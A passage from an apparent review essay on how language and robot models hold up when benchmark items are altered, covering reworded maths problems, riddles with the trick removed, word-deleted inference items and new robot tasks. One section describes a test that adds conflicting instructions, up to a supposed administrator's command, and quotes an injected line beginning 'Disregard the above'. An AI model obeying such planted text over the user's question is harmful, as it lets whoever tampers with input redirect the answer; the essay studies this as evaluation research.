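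The study includes no model newer than December 2024, so its scores aren't a reliable guide to what models can do in 2026.

### Seven kinds of change

In August 2026, Golsefid published a broader test built from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. The 4,473 variants that passed its checks belong to seven families, each with five levels. Six families leave the correct answer unchanged, and the seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline to answer or point out the problem.

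This table gives the results for four models as percentages. The first row shows ordinary accuracy, and the other rows show scores that give more weight to variants in which more of the text changed.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Spelling errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
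| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Unanswerable question | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still performed well after changes to the wording, layout and background. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected them, which fits the result for the filtered NoOp clauses. Such sentences affected GPT-4o-mini much more.

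Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. The instructions ranged from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a supposed administrator's command at level 5. Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline. GPT-4o-mini reached that point at level 2 and Phi-4-mini at level 4, while the two stronger models reached it only at level 5.

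The five levels of unanswerable question are different types of problem rather than degrees of severity. The models correctly declined 92% to 95% of questions with essential information missing and 78% to 90% of those that cited fabricated evidence. They did worse when a value couldn't yet be known (36% to 74%) or the question involved an invented entity (33% to 67%). When the premise was impossible, Phi-4-mini objected 47% of the time. The other three models objected only 7% or 8% of the time and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

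### Mathematics, obedience or abstention

A model can score low on conflicting instructions without being bad at mathematics, because the underlying problems are the same ones that o4-mini solves 98% of the time. Suppose the kiwi problem ended with "Disregard the above and subtract Saturday's kiwis." The answer key would still give 190, but a model that followed the added sentence would answer 44 + 88 − 58 = 74. That answer is a mistake if someone has tampered with the question, but it may be what the user wants if the user wrote the sentence. The test therefore mainly measures which instructions a model follows, and its scoring always gives priority to the original question. A fairer version would tell the model beforehand who is allowed to change the task.

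Problems with impossible premises don't test mathematical skill either. If Oliver picks 44 kiwis an hour on the surface of the Sun, a model that says he will have 132 after three hours has multiplied correctly. Phi-4-mini was the weakest of the four models at ordinary problems but by far the best at objecting to impossible ones.

Golsefid had told all the models not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise or an impossible scenario, so the other models were also failing to follow an instruction. That makes it hard to excuse their answers on the ground that school problems are often whimsical. The scores don't show whether the models overlooked the impossibility or detected it and calculated anyway. A comprehension check could ask separately whether the situation is possible. If a model answers no but still gives 132 for the full question, it has the relevant knowledge and isn't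 using it.

The test also needs answerable questions with the same warning. Without them, an evaluator couldn't tell a model with good judgement from one that refuses every question, because refusing everything would earn a perfect score on the unanswerable questions.

The four models were not among the strongest available in August 2026, so the study doesn't show whether the best models still have these two weaknesses. Improving on one test could also make a model worse on another, because NoOp rewards ignoring an odd detail, while a problem with an impossible premise requires the model to object to one.

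## Riddles with the trick removed

Difficulty could explain some of the failures on the edited mathematics problems, but an altered riddle can be easier than the original, like Luchins's extinction problem. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in popular riddles so that the obvious answer became the right one.

In the main example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solver has to explain how this is possible, and the answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the solver only has to count the days. A model that still looks for a horse with an odd name is using a method the new question doesn't need.

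### Thirty pairs of questions

The researchers, who work at Princeton University, collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each, with the same layout and about the same length. These four pairs show how little they had to change:

| Original riddle | Answer | Altered version | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have 10 peaches, lose 7 and now have 7. How? | You kept the 7 that you took away | You have 10 peaches, lose 3 and now have 7. How? | 10 − 3 = 7 |
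| Which is largest: circle, square or triangle? | Triangle, which has the most letters | Which is largest: a tiny triangle, a medium circle or a large rectangle? | The large rectangle |
| Three girls share one umbrella and stay dry. How? | It isn't raining | Three girls share three umbrellas in the rain and stay dry. How? | They have one each |
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each. How? | They are a grandfather, a father and a son | Two fathers and two sons catch four fish and get one each. How? | There are four people |

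The researchers asked nine language models all 60 questions ten times each, in separate sessions, for a total of 5,400 answers. They asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. A tenth model marked each answer right or wrong and classified the explanation as inventive (relying on a trick) or literal. A person independently marked 240 of the answers and agreed closely with the tenth model. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each on paper, three of each kind, with no time limit.

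The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly compared with 50.5% of the originals.

On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' wrong answers, or about 45% of all their answers, relied on a trick. Fascendini and colleagues compare this with a figure of 57.6% for people, but that is the share of people's errors on the *original* riddles that came from taking the question literally. (In the rest, people looked for a trick and chose a wrong one.) Comparing how much each group changed its approach is more informative. People used a trick on 63.3% of the original riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones, so they evidently weren't just answering everything literally. The models used one on 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones.

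### Interference from a remembered answer

Many of these riddles were probably in the models' training data. To measure how well each model had memorized each riddle, the researchers gave it the first 40% of the words and told it to reproduce the rest word for word. They had first tried other cut-offs, but the first 20% often didn't identify the riddle, and after 60% little remained except a stock closing question that any model could predict.

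This table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost word for word, along with its accuracy on both versions:

| Model | Riddles recalled | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
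| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Models that recalled more riddles generally did better on the originals. The better a model recalled a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original but the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

This is stronger evidence of interference than the drop in accuracy alone. A model might do badly on altered riddles because the questions are odd, the answer key is faulty, or it treats anything resembling a riddle as a trick question. None of these explanations predicts that its memory of a particular riddle should matter. If good recall were only a sign of a strong model or an easy riddle, it should go with higher scores on both versions. The analysis also accounted for differences between models and between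 riddles. We would expect these opposite effects if a remembered answer helps with the original riddle and interferes with the altered one.

The effect is modest, though. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered version. The same increase would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%. Memory of particular riddles is probably only part of the explanation. The three models with the poorest recall still failed between 43% and 50% of the altered riddles, perhaps because they had learned that such questions usually have a trick.

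Good recall doesn't always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its score fell only 10 points on the altered versions, compared with 63 for Opus. The study doesn't explain why the two differ so much.

### Whether the altered questions are fair

Some altered riddles still have a valid trick answer. In the version of the cowboy riddle that the models received, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, so his horse could still be called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the intended answers, but after finding cases like this they decided to count valid alternatives as correct. The figures above use this more lenient scoring, and the models' scores also dropped under the strict scoring.

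At least one pair has a deeper problem, because the answer to the altered riddle doesn't reveal how the solver read it. The original mentions a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks for a spelling without any T's, and the expected answer is that this is impossible because "that" contains a T. But a solver who takes "that" to mean the whole warning about the crossing would also say it's impossible.

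The wording also gives a reason to look for a trick. Nine of the altered questions ask how something is possible, which in ordinary conversation implies that something puzzling needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar defence, that expecting a trick is rational if nearly every riddle in the training data has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question they are given needs one. That seems to describe the error correctly, but the models may still be following a sensible rule in an unusual case.

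People answered the same questions and mostly took them literally, so the literal reading can't be very hard to find. But each person saw both kinds of question in one sitting and could have learned that some had no trick, while the models saw every question alone. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so the scores can't show whether a remembered answer would interfere with people's responses in the same way. Testing people who know the originals well would be worthwhile.

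An evaluator could also ask a more closed question. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) rewrote 43 altered puzzles this way in *PHANTOM RECALL*. One asks how a dog crossed a river without a bridge and without getting wet. The closed version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The cowboy puzzle could ask whether he left on Monday because three days had passed or because of his horse's name. This wording no longer suggests that the answer must be a trick, but it also points out the literal answer to a model that might have missed it.

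### The same logic in a new setting

Fascendini and colleagues report no component test that asks the same literal questions outside a riddle. For the cowboy riddle, the plain question might be "Someone arrives on Friday and stays for three days. On what day do they leave?" GPT-5.4 would very likely get this right, so a missing capability is already an unlikely explanation for a failure on that item. Testing every question this way would still be useful because it would give each one its own baseline. If a model got 98% of the plain questions right and 43% of the altered riddles, the riddle form would be the likely cause of the gap. If it got only 70% of the plain questions right, some of the items would have another problem, such as an incomplete answer key.

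Some items have no plain version. Seven of the altered questions end with "What am I?", including one about something that has cities, houses, forests, trees, water and fish. The accepted answers are Earth or a country, but it is hard to ask for either one without the question sounding like a riddle.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closer to the missing control. They edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial, then retold 64 of the edited puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some work. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so they can all end up maroon if each purple one meets a yellow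 one. The retold version replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch teams by the same rule.

All nine models tested on the retold puzzles scored 5 to 19 percentage points higher on them than on the edited puzzles. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Since the logic was the same, the familiar wording probably caused some of the failures on the edited puzzles.

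The size of the gap is less certain because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. Their instructions were to revise an edited puzzle until large models got it wrong, and to keep a retold puzzle only if the model that had rewritten it could solve it. Both rules widen the gap. But the retold puzzles keep the structure of the originals, so a model may still recognise them, which would narrow it.

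Malek and colleagues also read the solutions to the edited puzzles and found that some with right answers still showed interference from the original puzzles. OpenAI's o1 correctly said that the chameleons could all become the same colour, but it used the original puzzle's proof to get there. It showed that the original obstacle no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off. The researchers found unnecessary or mistaken material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 6 of those 38 had the right answer. In another 22, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the answer wrong.

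### Reasoning models that override a condition

All nine models in the Princeton study answered with their reasoning mode off, and they were asked for a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to work through the riddle. More reasoning might have helped them notice that the riddle had changed. In tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of 149 altered puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 29.5%. But other differences between the two models may also have contributed to the gap.

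In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by running several models with reasoning on and off. They wrote 80 altered puzzles based on ten familiar ideas. One changes the rabbit-breeding puzzle, in which the number of rabbits usually follows the Fibonacci sequence, by making the first pair "permanently infertile", so the number never changes.

They also had a second model compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution and judge whether the response took the changed condition into account. This let them look for signs of understanding in the same attempt that succeeded or failed, rather than in a separate comprehension check. The test was generous, because the judge accepted a response if any part of it resembled a correct step.

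These are the results for three of the models on the puzzles:

| Model | Reasoning | Correct | Noticed the condition | Correct when it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 67.7% | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 73.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 52.8% | 79.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 65.9% | 94.1% | 70.1% |
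| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 65.6% | 94.1% | 69.4% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B identified the condition more often but solved far fewer puzzles. By these figures, it identified the condition and still gave a wrong answer in about 59% of its attempts. Most of these errors look like failures to adapt, because the same model solved two-thirds of the puzzles with reasoning off. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well in both modes, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

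The written reasoning shows that a model can notice a condition and still set it aside. In the rabbit puzzle, one reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as trivial and decided the phrase must mean temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle back into the Fibonacci problem. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model treated the statement as a typo.

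Jang and colleagues describe three patterns of this kind. A model may work through so many interpretations that it abandons the plain one, treat the wording as a user's mistake, or attend to only part of the instructions. The first two are good evidence that the model registered the condition. The third is ambiguous, because the model may never have registered the part it skipped. Treating the wording as a possible typo can also be reasonable, but a careful model would point it out and still answer the question as written.

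The researchers built a second set from 220 competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual conditions for each problem. After o4-mini filtered the results and a person checked the rest, 84 problems remained. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% on original problems from AIME, an American competition, and 29.6% on the altered ones. On problems from the MATH collection, it scored 85.5% on the originals and 30.6% on the altered ones.

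These drops are weaker evidence than the puzzle results, because the answer key is unreliable. Three of the six examples in the first version of the paper have faults:

- One asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction and gives 1/36, although (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) meets the same conditions and equals 1/84.
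- The third asks for the least possible value of a sum that can get ever closer to a limit but never reach it.

A model that solved the first two correctly would lose marks for it. The puzzles are probably safer because their answers are simple enough to check at a glance.

Jang and colleagues also tried to restore Qwen3-32B's performance on the altered mathematics problems by telling it that the question contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as given. The most effective of three such hints raised its score from 29.6% to 42.7% on the AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the MATH problems, with little effect on the originals. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had similar partial success with five smaller models, raising accuracy by 5 to 10 points by telling them not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge.

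Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short helped more on the altered AIME problems, raising its score to 51.5%, but it lowered the model's score on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. The long reasoning that misled the model on the altered problems evidently helped it on the originals. For o4-mini, more reasoning helped on altered problems too, raising its score on the MATH set from 26.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38.5% at the highest.

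These results are too mixed to predict how the nine models in the Princeton study would do on the altered riddles with reasoning on. Claude Opus 4.6 would be a good model to retest because it did best on the originals and worst on the altered versions. Its written reasoning might also show whether it overlooks the change from Friday to Monday or detects it and looks for a trick anyway.

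## Questions reworded or stripped of needed words

In the cases so far, researchers changed a task and tried to explain why a model's score fell. A score that doesn't fall needs explaining too. If someone deletes words needed to answer a question and a model still answers correctly, the model must be relying on something other than a full reading of the question.

### Deleting the nouns

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "The museum opened a new wing in April" contradicts the hypothesis "The museum has never opened a new wing." Without their nouns, the sentences become "The opened a new in" and "The has never opened a new." Nobody could be sure what these mean, but someone who had seen many such items might still guess contradiction because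 of "never".

That guess would often be right on MNLI, a widely used benchmark of this kind, because the people who wrote its hypotheses tended to use negation when they needed a contradiction. Writers for a later benchmark, ANLI, had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer clues.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted words from both benchmarks and tested eight large language models, along with older, smaller models fine-tuned for the task, such as RoBERTa. A program labelled every word by part of speech and then removed, for example, all the nouns. The researchers calculated the percentage of its above-chance performance that each model kept as 100(P − c)/(C − c), where C is the baseline score, P is the score after words were deleted and c is the chance score. On MNLI, RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. Chance is 33.3%, so it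 kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or about 72%.

| Model | Kept on MNLI without nouns | Kept on ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43% | 38% |

All the models that answered directly kept more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI, whatever their size. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, showed little difference between the two, but its test used only 400 items from each task.

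Raw accuracy would have made some models look more fragile than they were. With nouns removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them and kept only 22% of its performance as measured by raw accuracy. When the researchers corrected for its overall bias toward that answer, the figure rose to 49%.

### Memorised items or clues in the hypothesis

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its items even with words missing. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models for runs of 13 words from each item. They found the premises of about 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of MNLI's, so models held up better on the benchmark with less of its text in the data, MNLI. Items whose premises were found in the data also did not hold up better than the rest. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed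 a significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4.

To look for clues, the researchers trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and it got 54.3% of MNLI right. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the items it got wrong. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", OLMo lost more on the items the classifier got right. We would expect this reversal if the model was using those words. Two other open models showed the same pattern on MNLI, but GPT-4o and the other commercially hosted models did not.

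The best evidence comes from 368 new items, so memory of the items can't explain the results. The researchers took the premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models other than those tested wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some under instructions to avoid its known clues, and volunteers checked the answers. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they left only nouns and verbs, all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the other items.

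Such clues probably explain only part of the robustness, though. Even on the items written to avoid them, models kept far more of their performance than on ANLI. Other clues may remain, or the leftover verbs and adjectives may sometimes be enough for a sensible guess. The two sets also differ in length, and most items had only one volunteer to check them.

A third explanation is that the models already knew the subject. This is probably the case for BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. On its yes/no questions, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, although a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer.

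Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness by itself proves neither understanding nor memorisation. It doesn't disprove understanding either. Every model scored at least 93% on the new items without clues when the sentences were intact, so the models could evidently draw the inferences. MNLI scores can't show this, because a model can also do well on MNLI by following clues.

### One hundred reworded exam questions

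Rewording should be a gentler test, since the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase. The other, an indirect version, also replaced the names of people and things with descriptions, so that "Napoleon" might become "the general who lost at Waterloo".

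Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The researchers see the drop as a sign that the models relied on familiar wording. The indirect versions are weak evidence for this, because the solver has the extra task of working out who the general is before answering.

GPT-4o instead scored higher on the paraphrases, rising from 58.8% to 67.7%. It had written them itself, so it may have put the questions into a form that suited it or cleared up awkward wording. If so, a paraphrase can change a question's difficulty as well as its familiarity.

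But the rise may be a reporting error. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions, not 61.5%. The original scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are also the only ones that don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 96. If the breakdown is right, those two models averaged about 69% on the originals, and GPT-4o could have improved only if GPT-4o-mini outscored it on the originals. The average loss on the indirect versions would then be 11.5 points instead of 7.

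The sample is also too small for fine comparisons. With 96 questions, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and GPT-4o's reported rise amounts to eight or nine questions. The largest losses by subject, 19.8 points in both law and ethics, come to about three questions per model. DeepSeek-R1's results look faulty. It scored 29.2% on the originals, barely above guessing, and in a separate test it never filled in the missing word correctly, while the other models did so at least half the time. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a problem in how the test collected the model's answers seems more likely.

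### Real and invented names

A paraphrase keeps the facts the same, so a model can still use what it knows about them. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) changed the facts and kept the wording. It took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, with 12 questions about each, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the documents coherent, so events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. Each question had ten fictitious versions, and the models had to answer from the document alone.

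One question is how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The correct answer is 11. The question seems to be based on the article on France, where the dates are 1944 and 1958, so a model that recalled the real history would answer 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both the fictional and the real dates.

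All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The loss was larger, 6.5 to 8.1 points, on questions that needed reasoning and whose answers had changed. The paper's headline figure of 15.7% comes from one model on one type of question. Each fictitious question has a factual partner with the same structure, so the losses are unlikely to come from a difference in the reasoning required. Unfamiliar names might still be harder to keep track of. A version with ordinary but obscure names could test this.

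Tighidet and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer to a fictitious question was the right answer to the factual one. The rate was 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. When they kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates, which should have made the old facts easier to recall, the rate in four models was still about 2% to 3%. They conclude that models rarely skip the reasoning and recite a stored answer.

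These rates probably understate the share of errors that were recitations. In the test with real names, the researchers averaged over all questions and counted those without errors as zero, and the main results appear to use the same method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers to the reasoning questions. Given its rate of 2.0%, anywhere from about 2% to 19% of those answers could have been the factual answer, depending on whether the copying was scattered or concentrated in a few questions. Counting the copied answers would settle this, but even at the upper end, most of the errors would need another explanation.

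### Medical questions rebuilt from their answer choices

An evaluator can also leave the questions unchanged and look for signs that a model has seen them. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models only the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each question. Another model judged whether the written question tested the same knowledge as the original. The strongest model succeeded on 27% of the questions and the weakest on 9%.

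The researchers then compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could and couldn't reconstruct:

| Format | Could reconstruct | Could not reconstruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without answer choices | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

This could mean that memory of the questions helped, but Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that an easy question may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. For instance, if the choices are four vitamins, a model that knows the standard textbook facts has a fair chance of guessing the question.

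The researchers' own checks support this explanation. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could have been inferred from the choices and common textbook associations. Neither rater found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, although the prompt had discouraged such details. In another test, the researchers gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions to complete. Naming the benchmark did not change, on average, how closely the completions matched the real text, and near-exact matches were rare.

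Multiple-choice scores are closer to the ceiling, so the larger gap without answer choices isn't good evidence that memory matters more there. Measured as odds ratios, the two gaps are almost identical, at about 1.8.

A better test would change the questions so that their answers change. If reconstructable questions are merely easier, models should still do better on their altered versions, but if models remember the originals, they should do worse, as they did with altered versions of the riddles they had memorised.

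### What each explanation predicts

Recall, shortcuts and competence can all produce a high score on an unaltered benchmark, but they predict different results when the questions change:

| Change | Recall of the item | Shortcut | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Accuracy falls if the memory depends on the exact wording | Accuracy holds if the clue survives | Accuracy holds |
| Deleting needed words | Accuracy holds if the item is still recognisable | Accuracy holds until the clue is deleted too | Accuracy falls towards chance |
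| Altering a fact so that the answer changes | The model gives the old answer | The model gives whatever answer the clue suggests | The model gives the new answer |

Stable accuracy after rewording is compatible with all three. A robot that ignores its instructions will also perform equally well whatever their wording. Deleting needed words is more informative because only after this change should a competent reader fail. However, general knowledge can make up for the missing evidence, as it apparently did on BioASQ.

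Using more than one kind of change helps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took school mathematics problems that three models could solve without writing out their reasoning, then either changed one number or paraphrased the text. When a number was changed in the English problems, the models still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27% to 32% of problems. This fell to 16% to 25% when the models could write out their reasoning. About a tenth of the edits had mistakenly left the answer unchanged, so the true rates of recall are probably lower.

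The models solved 70% to 86% of the paraphrased English problems without written reasoning, and at least 99% with it. Both results fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the models had memorised some answers but worked out most of them. The researchers selected only problems that the models had already solved, which may exaggerate the losses on the paraphrases.

The museum item could be tested similarly by changing the hypothesis to "The museum has never charged for entry to its new wing". The premise would no longer settle whether the hypothesis is true, so the correct answer would be neutral. A model that still answers contradiction may be relying on the word "never" or repeating a memorized answer to the original item. To find out which, an evaluator could put "never" into newly written neutral hypotheses, which the model can't have memorized.

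## Robots given a new instruction in a familiar scene

A model's score may hold steady after a question is reworded because the model responds to the question's meaning or because it barely uses the wording. With a robot, an evaluator can often tell which by watching its actions. Several teams have recently put robot models in scenes the models had trained in and given them a different task.

### Learning a task from the picture

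A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. One widely tested example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and placing it on a plate. Most studies use 40 of its tasks, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A model trains on demonstrations of these tasks and then attempts the same tasks, and the simulator records whether each attempt, or episode, succeeds. The model π0.5 succeeds in 94% to 97% of episodes, depending on who runs the test.

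In most of the suites, each arrangement of objects has only one task, so a model can learn what to do from the picture alone. The exception is Goal, whose ten tasks all start from the same arrangement.

### The same bowl, a different destination

In March 2026, Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, kept LIBERO's starting scenes and wrote 59 new instructions for them. They checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp the objects and reach the destinations. π0.5 then attempted every original and new task 20 times. It scored 97% on the original Spatial and Goal tasks, 100% on Object and 81% on Long, but only 21.4% on the new tasks:

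| What changed | Example | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| The destination | Put the bowl on the stove instead of the plate | 0 of 260 (0%) |
| Which of several similar objects | Pick up the bowl next to the plate instead of the one next to the ramekin | 11 of 100 (11%) |
| The type of action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

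The result for destinations is the most surprising, because only the end point differs and the robot has to pick up the same object and make the same type of movement.

π0.5 had also practised some of these placements elsewhere. The original Goal tasks include putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on top of the cabinet. π0.5 failed only 6 of its 200 Goal episodes, so even if all six failures were on one task, it succeeded at least 14 times out of 20 on each. Yet in the Spatial scenes it failed all 80 times when the destination changed from the plate to the stove, and all 80 times when it changed from the plate to the cabinet.

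The Goal results serve as a rough component test. They suggest an adaptation failure but don't prove one, because the stove and cabinet are in different places in the other scenes and the arm has to follow a different path.

The instruction did sometimes affect π0.5's behavior. When told to open the middle drawer in a Spatial scene, which is another of the Goal tasks, it succeeded 13 times out of 20, although its demonstrations in those scenes only involved moving a bowl. It never opened the bottom drawer. Hou and Zhao suggest that π0.5 succeeds when a new instruction happens to match something from its training, which would explain why its success with new objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task.

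Three other models solved between 3% and 9% of the new tasks. These scores are weaker evidence about adaptation because the models solved fewer than half of the original tasks.

### 95.8% on rewordings and 0.75% on new tasks

LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of the benchmark, includes both neutral and method-changing edits. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* to compare π0.5 with their own model. For π0.5, they averaged the results published by LIBERO-Pro's creators rather than rerunning the model.

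Their own model starts from Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model. It learned robot control by trial and error in simulation, with no demonstrations, and it writes out its reasoning before each movement.

| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects with a different appearance | 96.0% | 60.2% |
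| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

A robot that ignored its instructions would produce both the 95.8% and the 0.75%. Suppose that in one scene it has only ever practised putting the bowl on the plate, and does so whatever anyone tells it. It will succeed about as often as before if someone rewords the instruction, and fail every time if asked to put the bowl on the stove. Only the new tasks distinguish this robot from one that follows its instructions.

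Hou and Zhao report that LIBERO-Pro's creators found more direct evidence. Some models made identical movements even when the instruction was meaningless text.

Still, π0.5 can't be ignoring its instructions everywhere. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a model that ignored its instructions could succeed in at most about 10% of episodes, and π0.5 succeeded in 97%. It seems to use the instruction to choose among movements it learned in training, at least when the scene alone doesn't determine which one to make.

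When positions were swapped, the instruction stayed the same, so a failure to use the instruction can't explain why π0.5 dropped to 20.8%. A memorised movement can explain the drop, because the arm would go to where the object used to be. Memorised movements would also explain the failures on new tasks.

The second model's results show that the new tasks are feasible. Its relative degradation on them was 23%, compared with 99% for π0.5, even though it did much worse than π0.5 on the original tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. This is plausible, but the comparison can't identify the cause because the models also differ in size and in what they learned before robot training.

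### What the robot does when it fails

If π0.5 repeats practised movements, it should fail a new task by carrying out the old one. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because a robot that drops the bowl gets the same score as one that places it on the wrong surface.

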